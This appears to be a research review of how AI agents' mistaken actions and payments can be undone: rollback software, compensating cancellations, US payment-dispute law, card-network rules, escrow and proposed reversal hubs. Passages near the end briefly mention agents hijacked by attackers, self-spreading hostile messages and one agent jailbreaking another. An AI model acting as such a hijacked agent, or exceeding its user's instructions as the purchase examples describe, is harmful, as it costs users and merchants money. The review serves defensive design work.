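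Whether an action can be undone often depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed browser tab, Chromium and Firefox restored an unsaved draft from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored a draft from a rich-text editor. "Close tab" can therefore be reversible on one computer and irreversible on another.

Undoing an agent's action also depends on what other people have done since. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited another paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A method that removed only the agent's edit succeeded in all four. If both edits affected the same line, that method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

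In a similar experiment with a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have indicated a perfect recovery.

The classes are mainly a guide to when an agent should ask for approval before acting. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 2,158 earlier runs. The software would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per ordinary run. It would have asked before the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule of asking before any action that changes data would have covered 18 of those attacks, with almost as many interruptions. The other 11 were covered only because the rules treat web visits as possible leaks. The recordings can't show whether a person would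 have refused approval.

### Returning to a saved state

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel and then can't book a car. The customer has paid for a trip that the agent can't complete.

Researchers have built at least three kinds of software that could help undo agents' errors. One restores the agent to a saved state, another, called RAC, cancels bookings, and the third traces which decisions relied on a bad record. Only the people who built each one have tested it. RAC appeared at a computing conference in May 2026, while the other two and both sets of classes come from preprints.

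*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and the files in its working folder each time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point to return to and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the context and files from that point and adds the note.

In the travel example, the agent might return to the moment before it booked the flight. Its draft itinerary would disappear from the folder, but the airline and the hotel would keep the $700, because AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the folder. The agent would know about the bookings only if it had mentioned them in its note. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, warns that restoring an agent to an earlier state can make it repeat a payment.

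Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on work that stays inside the folder. They adapted 82 engineering assignments from existing tests. Each assignment had a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements, and after each attempt the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, an ordinary agent that continued from its latest state completed 62.2% of the assignments, and one with AgentRewind completed 87.8%.

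In another test, both kinds of agent resumed 50 runs in which the ordinary agent had got stuck. The ordinary agent finished 8% of them, and AgentRewind finished 30%.

The choice of assignments probably explains part of the gain. Many include steps that can destroy something a later requirement needs, so the ability to go back is unusually valuable. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks Zhuang and colleagues hadn't rewritten. The score there rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

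A version of AgentRewind that restored the context but left the files as they were completed only 43.9% of the assignments, far fewer than the ordinary agent that never went back. Losing track of what it has done seems to hurt an agent more than being stuck with its mistakes. This is the most relevant result for the travel example, where an agent that had forgotten two real bookings would be in a similar position, although nobody has tested AgentRewind on anything like travel.

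### Cancelling in the right order

RAC deals with the bookings themselves. It logs every command the agent gives and every reply. When the car booking fails, RAC first tries again, in case the fault is temporary, and then looks for an alternative, such as another hire firm. If neither works, it cancels everything in the log, starting with the actions that depended on earlier ones. For example, if the hotel gave a discount to passengers on that flight, RAC would cancel the room before the ticket. It then updates the agent's context with an account of what happened.

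This is a version of the saga, a 1987 method that pairs each step with a compensating action. A saga's designer knows the steps in advance, but an agent often chooses each step as it goes, so RAC works out the order of cancellation afterwards from the log. SagaLLM, which Chang and Geng proposed in 2025, has a language model plan the whole task at the start, including any cancellations. If something unexpected happens, the model makes a new plan.

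RAC also needs the command that cancels each action. A developer can specify this command, and otherwise a language model predicts it. If RAC finds no cancelling command, it treats the original action as having had no lasting effect, so it would skip a non-refundable ticket as though the agent had never bought it. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. Waghmare and Sufi's software instead treats an unknown action as irreversible, which is much safer.

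RAC also treats the trip as all or nothing. Many customers would rather keep the flight and the hotel and take taxis.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with written instructions on how to recover, and SagaLLM. They began with tasks whose descriptions listed what might go wrong. In airline customer service, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded 97% of the time and the ordinary agent 82%. Handing the customer over to a person also counted as success in these tasks.

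They then added three tests with failures that the instructions didn't mention. Two involve scheduling work on machines that break down. In the third, which resembles the failed trip, the agent books flights for three people one at a time, the last booking always fails, and the agent must cancel the first two. Each system tried each test three times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three times with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. The table gives the number of successes.

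| Test | Model | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine breaks down briefly | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine breaks down briefly | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine breaks down for good | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Machine breaks down for good | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Third flight booking fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
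| Third flight booking fails | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RAC did best overall, but on the flight bookings it succeeded twice with the weaker model and never with the stronger one. Perera and colleagues suspect that the stronger model, GPT-5.4, hallucinated. Three tries are too few to tell, and newer models might do better. But a language model chose the cancelling commands in this test, and a wrong choice can leave a flight booked even if the log is accurate.

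SagaLLM's results deserve less weight because Perera and colleagues tested a version they had repaired themselves. Chang and Geng's code had failed when they tried to run it, and they got no reply when they wrote to ask about it. When they removed the limits on SagaLLM's planning in one test, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions as it repeatedly replanned. In a simulation, that wastes only computing time, but a real hotel might charge for every cancellation.

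### Keeping the bookings that are still good

RAC cancels everything, which is wasteful if only one booking was wrong. Zhai and colleagues' software keeps more. When a customer changes the instructions, it looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new ones and can't simply be restored. It keeps the work before that action and undoes the rest, including later bookings that still suit the customer. In 1,008 simulated runs, the results were about as good as starting again from scratch, and the software wasted only about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

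In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) choose which steps to undo based on what each step relied on instead of when it happened. Suppose the hire firm refused the car because the agent had used another customer's record, which listed an age of 19. The agent had also used that record to pick a youth hostel, and then saved a note that the traveller likes hostels, but it hadn't used the record to choose the flight.

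Wang and colleagues' software requires the agent to record which stored notes and search results each step relied on. Once someone identifies the bad record, the software deletes it and follows the links forward to the hostel, the car and the new note. It keeps any step that has other support and reruns the unsupported steps that affect the final answer. It leaves the flight as it was. Randell and colleagues pointed out in 1978 that compensating for an error requires such a record.

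The software repairs only the agent's own records and answers, so somebody still has to cancel the hostel booking. In principle, a system like RAC could use tracing to identify which bookings to cancel, but neither team tested the two together.

The check for other support is also lenient. The software keeps a step if even one sound source supports part of it. If the agent had also relied on a map search showing that the hostel was near the station, the software might not undo the choice of hostel.

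To test the method, Wang and colleagues planted bad records in 150 invented cases, 49 of them about travel. They identified the bad records for every method, so the test doesn't measure how well the methods find them. All the methods used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The strongest competing method used a language model to judge what needed repair.

The first column of figures below gives the share of cases in which the agent's answer was right after the repair. The second, calculated from the published figures, gives the share that were still right when the agent got the same request again.

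| Method | Right after repair | Still right the second time | Calls to the model per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the agent's whole memory | 40.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Trace dependencies | 85.3% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Trace dependencies, then rerun every step | 84.0% | 78% | 24.0 |

Tracing did best at first, but more than a quarter of its repairs failed the second time. The problem was worst when the bad record was an old one that the agent should have replaced. In those cases, 78% of successful repairs didn't last. When only lasting repairs were counted, the language model's judgement did slightly better than tracing. Rerunning every step did better still, but needed about four times as many model calls as tracing alone.

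On a second set of 50 cases, adapted from an existing benchmark, tracing scored 68% and the next best method scored 54%. Few of the errors came back.

These tests provide evidence that tracing can help correct an agent's answer, but very little evidence that it can stop a mistake from spreading from one note to the next. In the 150 cases, the software found 143 notes that might have derived from a bad record. It decided that 141 had other support, and it didn't withdraw any of them.

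### How rare rollback is

In a June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of 435 works had any mechanism for rollback, a term they use broadly to include compensating actions. By comparison, 269 dealt with how agents retrieve stored information.

Ding and colleagues started with 97 works, mostly surveys and closely related research, then followed citations in both directions and ran 15 further rounds of searches. Many of the searches looked specifically for work on rollback, deletion and permissions, so the low count can't be explained simply by a failure to look for it. Rollback may be even rarer in the field as a whole. But they didn't keep full records of what they rejected in the early rounds, and they don't claim that the collection is complete.

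The count of 27 works with rollback is approximate because the labels are not fully reliable. A second coder labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first coder's labels. The two agreed that 11 of these had rollback but disagreed about another 8. The true count could easily be several higher or lower, but it would still be far below 269.

Some of the 27 works restore an agent's stored information, others undo a half-finished task, and others try to reverse an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think the last kind is rarer than the total suggests, but they didn't count it separately.

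None of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' collection reported how often an agent recovered after its stored information had gone wrong, or what resources recovery required. Wang and colleagues report both. Ding and colleagues also found that rollback across several agents was missing. SagaLLM, one of the works they collected, coordinates several agents, but all of them carry out a single user's plan.

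### When the other side has agents too

In RAC's tests, the airlines and other businesses were programs that the researchers controlled and that already had commands for cancelling. No business had its own agents that might have acted on a booking or objected to a cancellation. Of all these tests, Waghmare and Sufi's experiment came closest to this situation, because someone else edited a file after the agent had, but both changes were visible to the software.

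Suppose the hotel also uses agents. The traveller's agent books the last room, so the hotel's agent turns away another guest and orders extra food from a caterer's agent. An hour later, the car booking fails. RAC can send the hotel a cancellation request, but its log covers only the traveller's agent, so it has no record of the other guest or the caterer. It also has no authority over either. Tracing stops there too, because the links exist only inside the system that recorded them.

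The traveller's agent might be unable to cancel the room if the traveller has since withdrawn its permission to act. Ding and colleagues found no tests of rollback after the original permission had lapsed.

The hotel could run its own recovery software and trace the caterer's order back to the booking. But if the caterer has already cooked the food, the hotel can't send it back. Unless a hub had kept all the deals provisional until the agent found a car, someone would have to decide whether the traveller, the hotel or the caterer pays for the food, and none of these systems has a way to decide that.

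## Refunds and disputes over payments made by AI agents, 2025–2026

If an AI agent buys the wrong thing and the seller refuses to cancel, the customer may still get the money back, because card networks and banks can already reverse some payments. Whether they can reverse a particular payment depends mainly on how the agent paid.

### One mistaken purchase, four ways to pay

Suppose a woman in the United States asks her AI agent to buy a water filter for about $400, and it buys the wrong model for $800. The shop delivers what the agent ordered, and nobody has stolen anything.

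| How the agent paid | Does the payment count as authorised? | Who can reverse it, and until when? | Who probably bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her credit card | Probably | The card issuer, if she disputes the charge within 60 days of the statement | The shop if she wins, otherwise she does |
| A transfer from her bank account | Probably | Only the shop, by giving a refund | She does |
| A wire from her company's account | Yes, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | The company, until its bank accepts the order | The company |
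| A stablecoin | Yes, if the agent signed within its powers | Only the shop, by giving a refund | She does |

Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, a credit card charge is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, an agent that went beyond its instructions could still have such authority, so the woman would struggle to call the charge unauthorised. But she can dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, generally within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge.

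If a card issuer upholds a customer's complaint about a filter her AI agent ordered by mistake, it credits her account and takes the money back from the shop. This chargeback is a new payment in the opposite direction, so it leaves the settled payments between the banks unchanged. Her case is weak if she keeps the filter, since the shop delivered what the agent ordered, but it is probably stronger if she refuses the parcel.

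Transfers from a consumer's bank account fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E. If a consumer gives someone the means to use her account, that person's transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. She has 60 days after a statement to report an unauthorised transfer, but this doesn't help her with transfers that count as authorised. The law firm FBT Gibbons calls this a gap in the law, because Regulation E treats a transfer as either authorised or unauthorised. The firm adds that the US consumer finance regulator hasn't directly addressed agents that exceed their instructions.

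Commercial wires fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law. If a company and its bank have agreed on a security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment generally binds the company even if nobody authorised it. The company can cancel the order until the bank accepts it, which the bank usually does by sending the money on. After that, the company needs the bank's agreement or a payment system rule that allows cancellation.

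Once the shop's bank has accepted the payment, the banks can agree to cancel it only if the order was unauthorised or the sender paid twice, paid the wrong recipient or paid more than it owed. None of these applies to the filter purchase, because the agent agreed to pay the $800 that the shop was owed.

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins without human involvement. The payment settles instantly, and FBT Gibbons points out that neither buyer nor seller has any right to a chargeback. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but most do so only at the request of a court or the police, and wouldn't do it over a small purchase.

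### Cancelling the purchase itself

A buyer might get her money back if the law lets her undo the purchase. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Section 10 lets an individual undo a transaction if she made an error while dealing with the other party's "electronic agent", such as a shop's ordering software, and the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have used or benefited from it.

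A man who orders filters on a site without a confirmation page and types 11 instead of 1 could return all 11 unopened. The shop can't remove this right in its terms. By contrast, the Singapore court in Quoine's case looked mainly to the exchange's terms to decide whether Quoine could reverse a trade.

The rule fits AI agents poorly. It covers an error by the individual, and here the woman's agent made the error. A court might treat the agent's error as hers, but the shop could then reply that the agent had clicked through the shop's confirmation page. Her company couldn't use the rule, because it protects only individuals.

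### Who pays when the agent misunderstands?

The hardest disputes concern purchases that are neither clearly authorised nor clearly unauthorised. A second Mondaq article, from the same series as FBT Gibbons's analysis, calls them "misauthorized". In these cases, the user gave a genuine agent a task and the shop had no reason for doubt, but the user didn't want the result.

The first Mondaq alert gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the user must clear customs and recheck her bags. The booking meets every condition she set, but she might argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable too. US payment law doesn't settle such a dispute between the user and the company providing the agent. A court would have to consider what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

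When a card dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, though it was often the party least able to prevent it. Large merchants can use contracts to pass the loss to the company that provides the agent, but small merchants seldom have the bargaining power to get such terms. Customers who simply regret a purchase can also falsely claim a problem with delivery, just as traders can claim that a bad trade was a typing error.

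A fault in a popular agent could make chargebacks much worse for a small shop. If the agent placed 300 wrong orders with the shop in a day, the chargebacks would arrive weeks later, after the shop had sent the goods and paid its suppliers. Merchants with many chargebacks also risk penalties or losing their payment processor. Some may therefore refuse orders from agents, much as some traders stayed out of the market when they feared their trades would be cancelled.

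### What the card networks changed in 2026

Visa's public rulebook has dealt with agents explicitly since April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the new framework to 18 April. The rules require identity checks and a payment token, which substitutes for the card number. Visa describes on its developer site how users approve an instruction to an agent by using a passkey, a login that a phone can confirm with a fingerprint.

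According to the AI company TinyFish, Visa now requires an agent's provider to keep a record of the cardholder's consent and to tell the cardholder when a payment instruction expires. The agent must use only the criteria that the cardholder set. The provider must also keep order confirmations, showing the goods, the price and the merchant's contact details, for at least 120 days.

These rules improve the evidence but do not create a new right to a refund. TinyFish found no category for agents' errors in Visa's public dispute rules, so a customer would have to report the purchase as ordinary online fraud, which is a poor fit because she had authorised the agent. An undated article in PPC Land reports that Visa is developing dispute and chargeback rules for agents, partly because banks worry about customers who say that an agent misread their request.

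Mastercard has also concentrated on evidence. On 5 March 2026, its chief digital officer announced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026). According to PPC Land, it creates a single record of the cardholder's identity and instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant. *Mastercard to strengthen trust in agentic commerce*, published by Payments Industry Intelligence, explains that nobody can alter the record afterwards, so the customer, merchant and bank can all use it in a dispute to check whether the agent kept within its limits. But FBT Gibbons found nothing about AI agents in Mastercard's public rules for processing transactions.

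### American Express's promise

American Express went further and promised to cover some agents' errors itself. American Express announced the protection on 14 April 2026 as something it would offer "in the future". Its terms appear in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*:

- The customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered with the company and use its software kit.
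- The agent must have sent the company a purchase instruction that the customer had authenticated.
- The purchase must differ from that instruction.
- The customer must first try to return the goods, where possible.

The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges caused by the error. If the woman had approved "this model of filter, up to $400", her $800 purchase should qualify. If she had asked for "the best filter", it might not, because the company may reject claims that depend on subjective or unverifiable wording.

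This is a compensating action that the hub pays for. The sale can stand and the shop can keep its money, so nobody further down the chain has to return anything. Central bankers solved the problem of unwinding bank payments similarly, by finding someone else to cover the loss.

American Express's protection gives users a reason to write precise instructions, because purchases based on vague ones may not be covered. But the agent's developer has less reason to prevent errors if American Express pays for them. American Express could restore that incentive by charging developers for errors or removing careless ones from its register. Its published terms don't mention either measure, though they allow it to suspend or limit agents' purchases at any time.

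American Express is better placed than most to judge these claims because it often acts as the card issuer, the network and the merchant's payment company at once. It therefore has both the cardholder's and the merchant's records for many transactions. With other cards, separate companies usually hold those records.

### What a dispute now has to prove

A merchant defending an online card payment has traditionally had to show that the real cardholder was involved and that the goods arrived. When an agent makes the purchase, somebody also has to show what the user asked for and compare it with what the agent bought. TinyFish adds that the agent should save the merchant's refund terms at the time of purchase, because the terms may change later.

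A secure record of the user's instructions settles easy cases, such as an agent spending $800 when its limit was $400. TinyFish gives a harder example, in which a user allows an agent to spend "under $500 at travel merchants" and it books the wrong flight for less than that. The record shows that the agent kept within its limits, but not why it chose that flight or whether the user had clearly specified the right one. Asking the user to approve each purchase would produce better evidence and prevent more errors, but would remove much of the convenience of using an agent.

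Neither the networks' announcements nor the legal commentary on them includes figures for how many agent purchases customers dispute or who wins. There may have been few disputes so far, since in April Fortune (2026) described adoption as relatively limited. According to The Paypers, Chargebacks911 has warned that the industry has largely failed to address how to resolve disputes over agent purchases. The company has an interest in saying so because it sells dispute-handling services, but Visa's lack of a dispute category for agent purchases supports its point.

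Some evidence suggests that AI agents often fail at shopping. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2026 announcement by Visa that almost half of the runs in its new test of AI shopping had failed. This failure rate doesn't predict how many purchases will be disputed, because an agent can fail without buying anything.

### Holding the money until delivery

A hub can hold the money until the seller delivers, instead of reversing a payment afterwards. Card companies already do something similar when they set aside money for a booking and let the merchant collect it later. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) proposes a way to do this with stablecoins. The three work for XDC AI, which would operate the first version, and their paper presents a design with no measured results.

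The money goes into escrow, which here means a program on a blockchain that can pay it only to the seller, less a fee, or back to the buyer. A flight booking would go through these steps:

1. **Quote.** The airline reserves a seat for a limited time, and the agent receives a signed offer with the price, deadlines and refund terms.
2. **Hold.** The agent accepts, and the money moves into escrow.
3. **Fulfilment.** The airline issues the ticket, and software run by the operator signs a receipt.
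4. **Capture.** The operator submits the receipt, and the escrow pays the airline.
5. **Refund.** If the customer later cancels, the airline's own rules determine how much she gets back.

The main difficulty is that the escrow and the airline's booking system run on separate clocks. If the hold on the money ends too early, the buyer could take her money back just as the airline issues the ticket. If it ends too late, her money could remain tied up after the airline has released the seat. The protocol therefore sets three deadlines, as in this example:

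| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11:50 | Last moment for the airline to issue the ticket |
| 11:59 | The buyer can take back any money still in escrow |
| 12:00 | The airline's reservation of the seat expires |

Between 11:50 and noon the seat is still reserved, but the operator's software will not request a ticket. This leaves time for the operator to submit the receipt and for the payment to become final on the blockchain. Mohammadkhani and colleagues expect this to take under five minutes. If the payment is delayed past 11:59, the buyer could end up with both the ticket and her money, and the operator must then pay the airline.

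The escrow also depends on someone's report that the seller has delivered. For flights and parcels, the receipt proves only that the operator's software reported a ticket or a shipment, and the buyer has a short period, such as 24 hours, to challenge it. For a repair at the buyer's home, the seller's own statement is enough, and the buyer might have 72 hours to challenge it. For freelance work, the money stays in escrow until the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter decides.

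After a payment is captured, refunds come first from the seller's account, then from money held back from its earlier sales, and finally from a pool funded by the operator's fees. A clearing house covers defaults in a similar order, and both are vulnerable to too many claims arriving at once. To limit this risk, the operator caps the refunds that each seller might leave unpaid, and it must count each offer toward the cap as soon as it issues the offer. Otherwise, a seller at $90,000 of a $100,000 cap could receive a hundred $1,000 orders at once, each of which would appear to fit. Agents acting in parallel make such simultaneous orders more likely.

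Escrow protects the buyer if the seller doesn't deliver, but it helps much less when an agent orders the wrong thing. If the shop sends the $800 filter, it gets paid, and a refund depends on its returns policy. Even if the woman notices the mistake while the money is in escrow, only the operator can release it early. Otherwise she must wait for the hold to expire, and by then the shop may have sent the filter and collected the money.

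### Stopping the agent doesn't stop its payments

Switching off an AI agent may not stop a payment it has already requested. In an example from Nandi and colleagues, an agent asks a company's payment service to pay a hotel $200, and the company pauses the agent when no reply arrives. The payment may still be waiting at the payment provider and go through minutes later, or it may already have gone through and only the reply was lost.

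If the company assumes the payment failed and books again, it may pay for two rooms. A hub that stopped an agent and immediately reversed its completed payments could also miss payments still being processed.

The company needs to know which payments have gone through and whether any more can. In Nandi and colleagues' method, the payment service records every payment before allowing it. When the company wants to stop payments, the service accepts no new ones, so the list of recorded payments is complete. The service then waits until each payment on the list has either gone through or become impossible, and asks the provider for the result. Sending the provider a cancellation request isn't enough, because the payment may go through first.

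Nandi and colleagues proved the logic with software that checks mathematical proofs, then tested a working version on a simulated payment provider. Of 864 generated cases, it correctly closed the accounts in 768 and left them open in the other 96, where a payment might still have happened. Some test programs kept repeating their requests. This never caused a double payment, but the service still had to ask the provider to find out what had happened to the first payment.

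Another test exposed a fault in the first version. One part of the service read that a payment was unfinished, and another part then recorded it as finished. When the first part recorded the outdated status, the service detected a contradiction and could never close the accounts. Nandi and colleagues fixed this by letting only one part read and update at a time, so the other parts now have to wait when the provider replies slowly.

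The method works only if every payment goes through the service. In one simulation, the service's records were identical in two runs, although the agent's side had paid $2 in one and $3 in the other, because the extra dollar had bypassed the service. A company that stops a faulty agent therefore also has to find any other card, password or account that the agent could have used to pay.

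## Proposals for a hub that could reverse dealings between AI agents, 2025–2026

A card network can reverse a payment, but it doesn't look for other deals that relied on that payment. Since 2025, researchers have proposed shared systems that would do more to reverse dealings between AI agents. Most are designs that their creators have tested only on simulated deals or not at all.

### Rollback as shared infrastructure

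Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argued in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents need outside systems to manage their dealings as well as training to behave well, just as roads need traffic lights as well as trained drivers. They describe nine kinds of system, including rollbacks, a term they use for any reversal. Rollbacks include both the means of undoing an action and a way to request it.

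They see three uses for rollbacks:

- **Undoing unwanted actions.** An agent may malfunction, or an attacker may hijack it.
- **Limiting contagion.** A harmful message can hijack an agent and make it send the same message to others. Whoever runs the messaging channel could withdraw the message.
- **Making trade possible.** Two users might let their agents trade on condition that an independent monitor can reverse the deal if one agent jailbroke the other, meaning it tricked the other into ignoring its instructions.

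Withdrawing a message protects agents that haven't read it yet, but others may already have acted on it. Chan and colleagues also give the example of a hijacked agent that sends out sensitive information, which is very hard to undo. A disclosure of data, like the one in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, isn't a transaction that a hub can cancel.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some actions can't be reversed, such as physical harm by a robot, and suggest prevention or compensation instead. They also expect merchants to resist, because demand is harder to predict if customers' agents undo orders at varying rates. Governments could intervene, as the United States did by giving cardholders a right to dispute charges. Reviewing requests for reversal would also take human or AI labour.

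Chan and colleagues warn mainly about moral hazard. If reversals are easy to get, developers have less reason to build good oversight into agents, and users have less reason to watch them. Whoever runs the reversals then bears the cost. Chan and colleagues suggest offering reversals on insurance terms, with a premium, a deductible or, as in Marron's plan for mistaken trades, a share of each loss.

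They leave open when a hub should undo a decision, which is the question that caused most of the trouble on financial exchanges.

### A decision that stays provisional

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, of the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, published a more detailed design, *RAILS*, in June 2026. It proposes a hub that would determine whether an agent did what its user asked, which payment systems don't check.

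In one of their examples, a user lets an agent spend up to $60 on a 100-watt laptop charger. The agent buys a 65-watt one for $45 from an approved shop, which ships exactly what the agent ordered. Under RAILS, the case would go through these steps:

1. Before the purchase, the parties sign a contract that states the task, the test for success, the minimum standard of evidence and the appeal period.
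2. The hub receives evidence of what happened and grades it. The agent's own report ranks lowest and a mathematical proof ranks highest. In between are signed statements, receipts from outsiders and records from tamper-resistant hardware.
3. Several verifiers, which may be programs, AI models or people, judge the result. Each must declare the evidence it used, and the hub ignores any verifier that relied on evidence below the minimum.
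4. The hub combines the remaining verdicts into a clearing decision and tells the payment system what to do.

An AI model acting as a verifier accepts the agent's report that the charger matches, but the hub ignores its verdict because the report falls below the minimum standard. Another verifier uses an outside product specification, which shows 65 watts. The hub decides that the agent stayed within its permission but failed the task.

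A clearing decision is provisional until four conditions hold:

- The evidence meets the agreed minimum.
- The verifiers' combined confidence reaches the agreed level.
- No conflict between verifiers remains unresolved.
- The appeal period has expired.

Until then, any payment system that has carried out the decision must be able to reverse it. An appeal sends the case back to the verifiers with any new evidence.

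In the charger example, the hub tells the card network to hold the payment or start reversing it. But the shop did nothing wrong, so it shouldn't lose the sale. The agent's provider could pay instead. In another of de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's examples, a programming agent fixes a fault for $1,500 but adds a component that the contract forbids. The hub withholds $200 of the fee to pay for removing the component, and holds the $500 in collateral that the agent's side had posted until the appeal period ends.

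### What RAILS proves and what it assumes

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan prove that the hub never orders a significant payment on evidence below the agreed minimum. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the rules, which forbid such payments. The proof doesn't show that the verdict is right, that the agreed minimum was sensible or that the collateral is large enough. It also assumes that verifiers honestly declare the evidence they used and that the hub grades the evidence correctly.

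A test of the hub design used 180 invented cases, with nine AI models as judges. When the models saw only an agent's own report, their approval rates for defective work ranged from 0% to 96.7%. Thirty pairs of cases had identical wording, but the work was sound in one case and defective in the other. No model approved the sound work in these pairs more often than the defective work. With the minimum standard in place, the hub approved none of the defective work.

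A strict minimum also blocks sound work that has little evidence behind it. In a simulation of deals worth between $1 and $100,000, a fixed high standard let nothing through. Relaxing it for small deals let 40.7% through, while the high standard still applied to 99.9% of the money.

The hub also withstood about 1.2 million simulated attempts to bypass the minimum. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe this test as a check that the software follows its own rules. They did not test any chain of dependent deals, so their results provide no evidence about cascades.

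The design also depends on payment systems that can reverse payments. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan list Coinbase's x402 among the systems that could carry out provisional decisions, although x402 has no chargebacks. They also say that when agents deal directly with each other, reversal is often "not slow but unavailable". For those deals, the hub must check the work before the money moves. After that, it can only determine who was at fault and estimate the loss.

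### Paying from a bond

Another approach is to repair what damage can be repaired and pay for the rest. In September 2026, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner proposed a system for this, called Recourse, in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*. The company that runs an agent locks up a bond before the agent acts. A contract fixes in advance what the agent may touch, how to repair any damage and how much to pay for what remains.

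For example, if an agent with permission to edit one part of a customer's database deletes too many records, the software first restores a backup. It then uses up to $1,000 from a $10,000 bond to pay the customer for each record still missing and for the database's downtime.

In a simulated database, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and repairs alone. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule did equally well. Recourse's use of a blockchain therefore matters only if the parties don't trust one company to hold the bond and pay out.

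A bond works less well when many failures happen together. A bond worth ten maximum payouts covered a burst of eight failures but was too small for a burst of sixteen. Recourse also excludes later effects that have no agreed limit, so it wouldn't cover much of the damage from a cascade.

### How far would an error spread?

An example with invented numbers shows how much a hub's power to reverse transactions might help. Suppose one mistaken transaction prompts two more a minute later, each of those prompts two more a minute after that, and so on. There are 63 transactions after five minutes and 2,047 after ten. The hub then stops the spread and reverses every transaction it can. If a tenth of them have effects outside the hub that it can't reverse, such as a delivery or a payment on another network, about 6 transactions remain if the hub acts after five minutes and about 205 if it acts after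 ten.

The table varies the delay and the share with outside effects.

| Hub stops the spread after | Transactions | Beyond reversal if 1% have outside effects | If 10% do | If 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 63 | About 1 | About 6 | About 19 |
| 10 rounds | 2,047 | About 20 | About 205 | About 614 |
| 15 rounds | 65,535 | About 655 | About 6,554 | About 19,661 |

The hub always reverses most of the transactions, but the number it can't reverse grows as fast as the cascade. Stopping the spread one round earlier helps about as much as halving the share of transactions with outside effects. Cutting that share from 10% to 1% helps only a little more than stopping the spread three rounds earlier.

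Chan and colleagues say that rollbacks are useful even if few organisations adopt them. This is true when a company corrects its own agent, but much less so for a cascade of transactions. If 90% of the 2,047 transactions in a ten-round cascade had effects outside the hub, the hub could not reverse about 1,842 of them.

The failure may also keep spreading outside the hub. About 102 of the transactions in the tenth round have effects outside it. If each of these prompts two more transactions on other networks within a minute, and each new transaction does the same, the number the hub cannot reverse rises from 205 to about 1,640 in three minutes.

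A hub that reverses transactions to contain one cascade could start another. In the 10% case, the hub cancels about 1,842 transactions at once. If one cancellation in ten leaves an agent short of something it has promised to deliver, about 184 agents will look for replacements at the same time. They may push up prices or take supplies from others, as firm B did when it had to buy back units it had already sold.

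Real cascades wouldn't double indefinitely, because agents run out of money, stock or permission. If each transaction prompted only half a transaction on average, the total would level off at about two transactions, and a hub would make little difference. A hub is most useful between these extremes, when errors spread quickly but the hub can still catch them early.

### Waiting for finality

Agents could also limit how far an error spreads by waiting until a transaction is final before relying on it. An agent that waits also holds back any delivery or outside payment. Suppose the hub takes ten minutes to detect the error, and a tenth of the transactions have outside effects. The last column shows the delay from waiting, measured as the time a chain of sound transactions takes to reach its tenth round.

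| Reversal window | What agents wait for | Transactions when the hub detects the error | Beyond reversal | Time to tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Nothing | 2,047 | About 1,125 | 10 minutes |
| 15 minutes | Nothing | 2,047 | About 205 | 10 minutes |
| 1 minute | Finality, every time | 63 | 31 | 20 minutes |
| 4 minutes | Finality, every time | 7 | 3 | 50 minutes |
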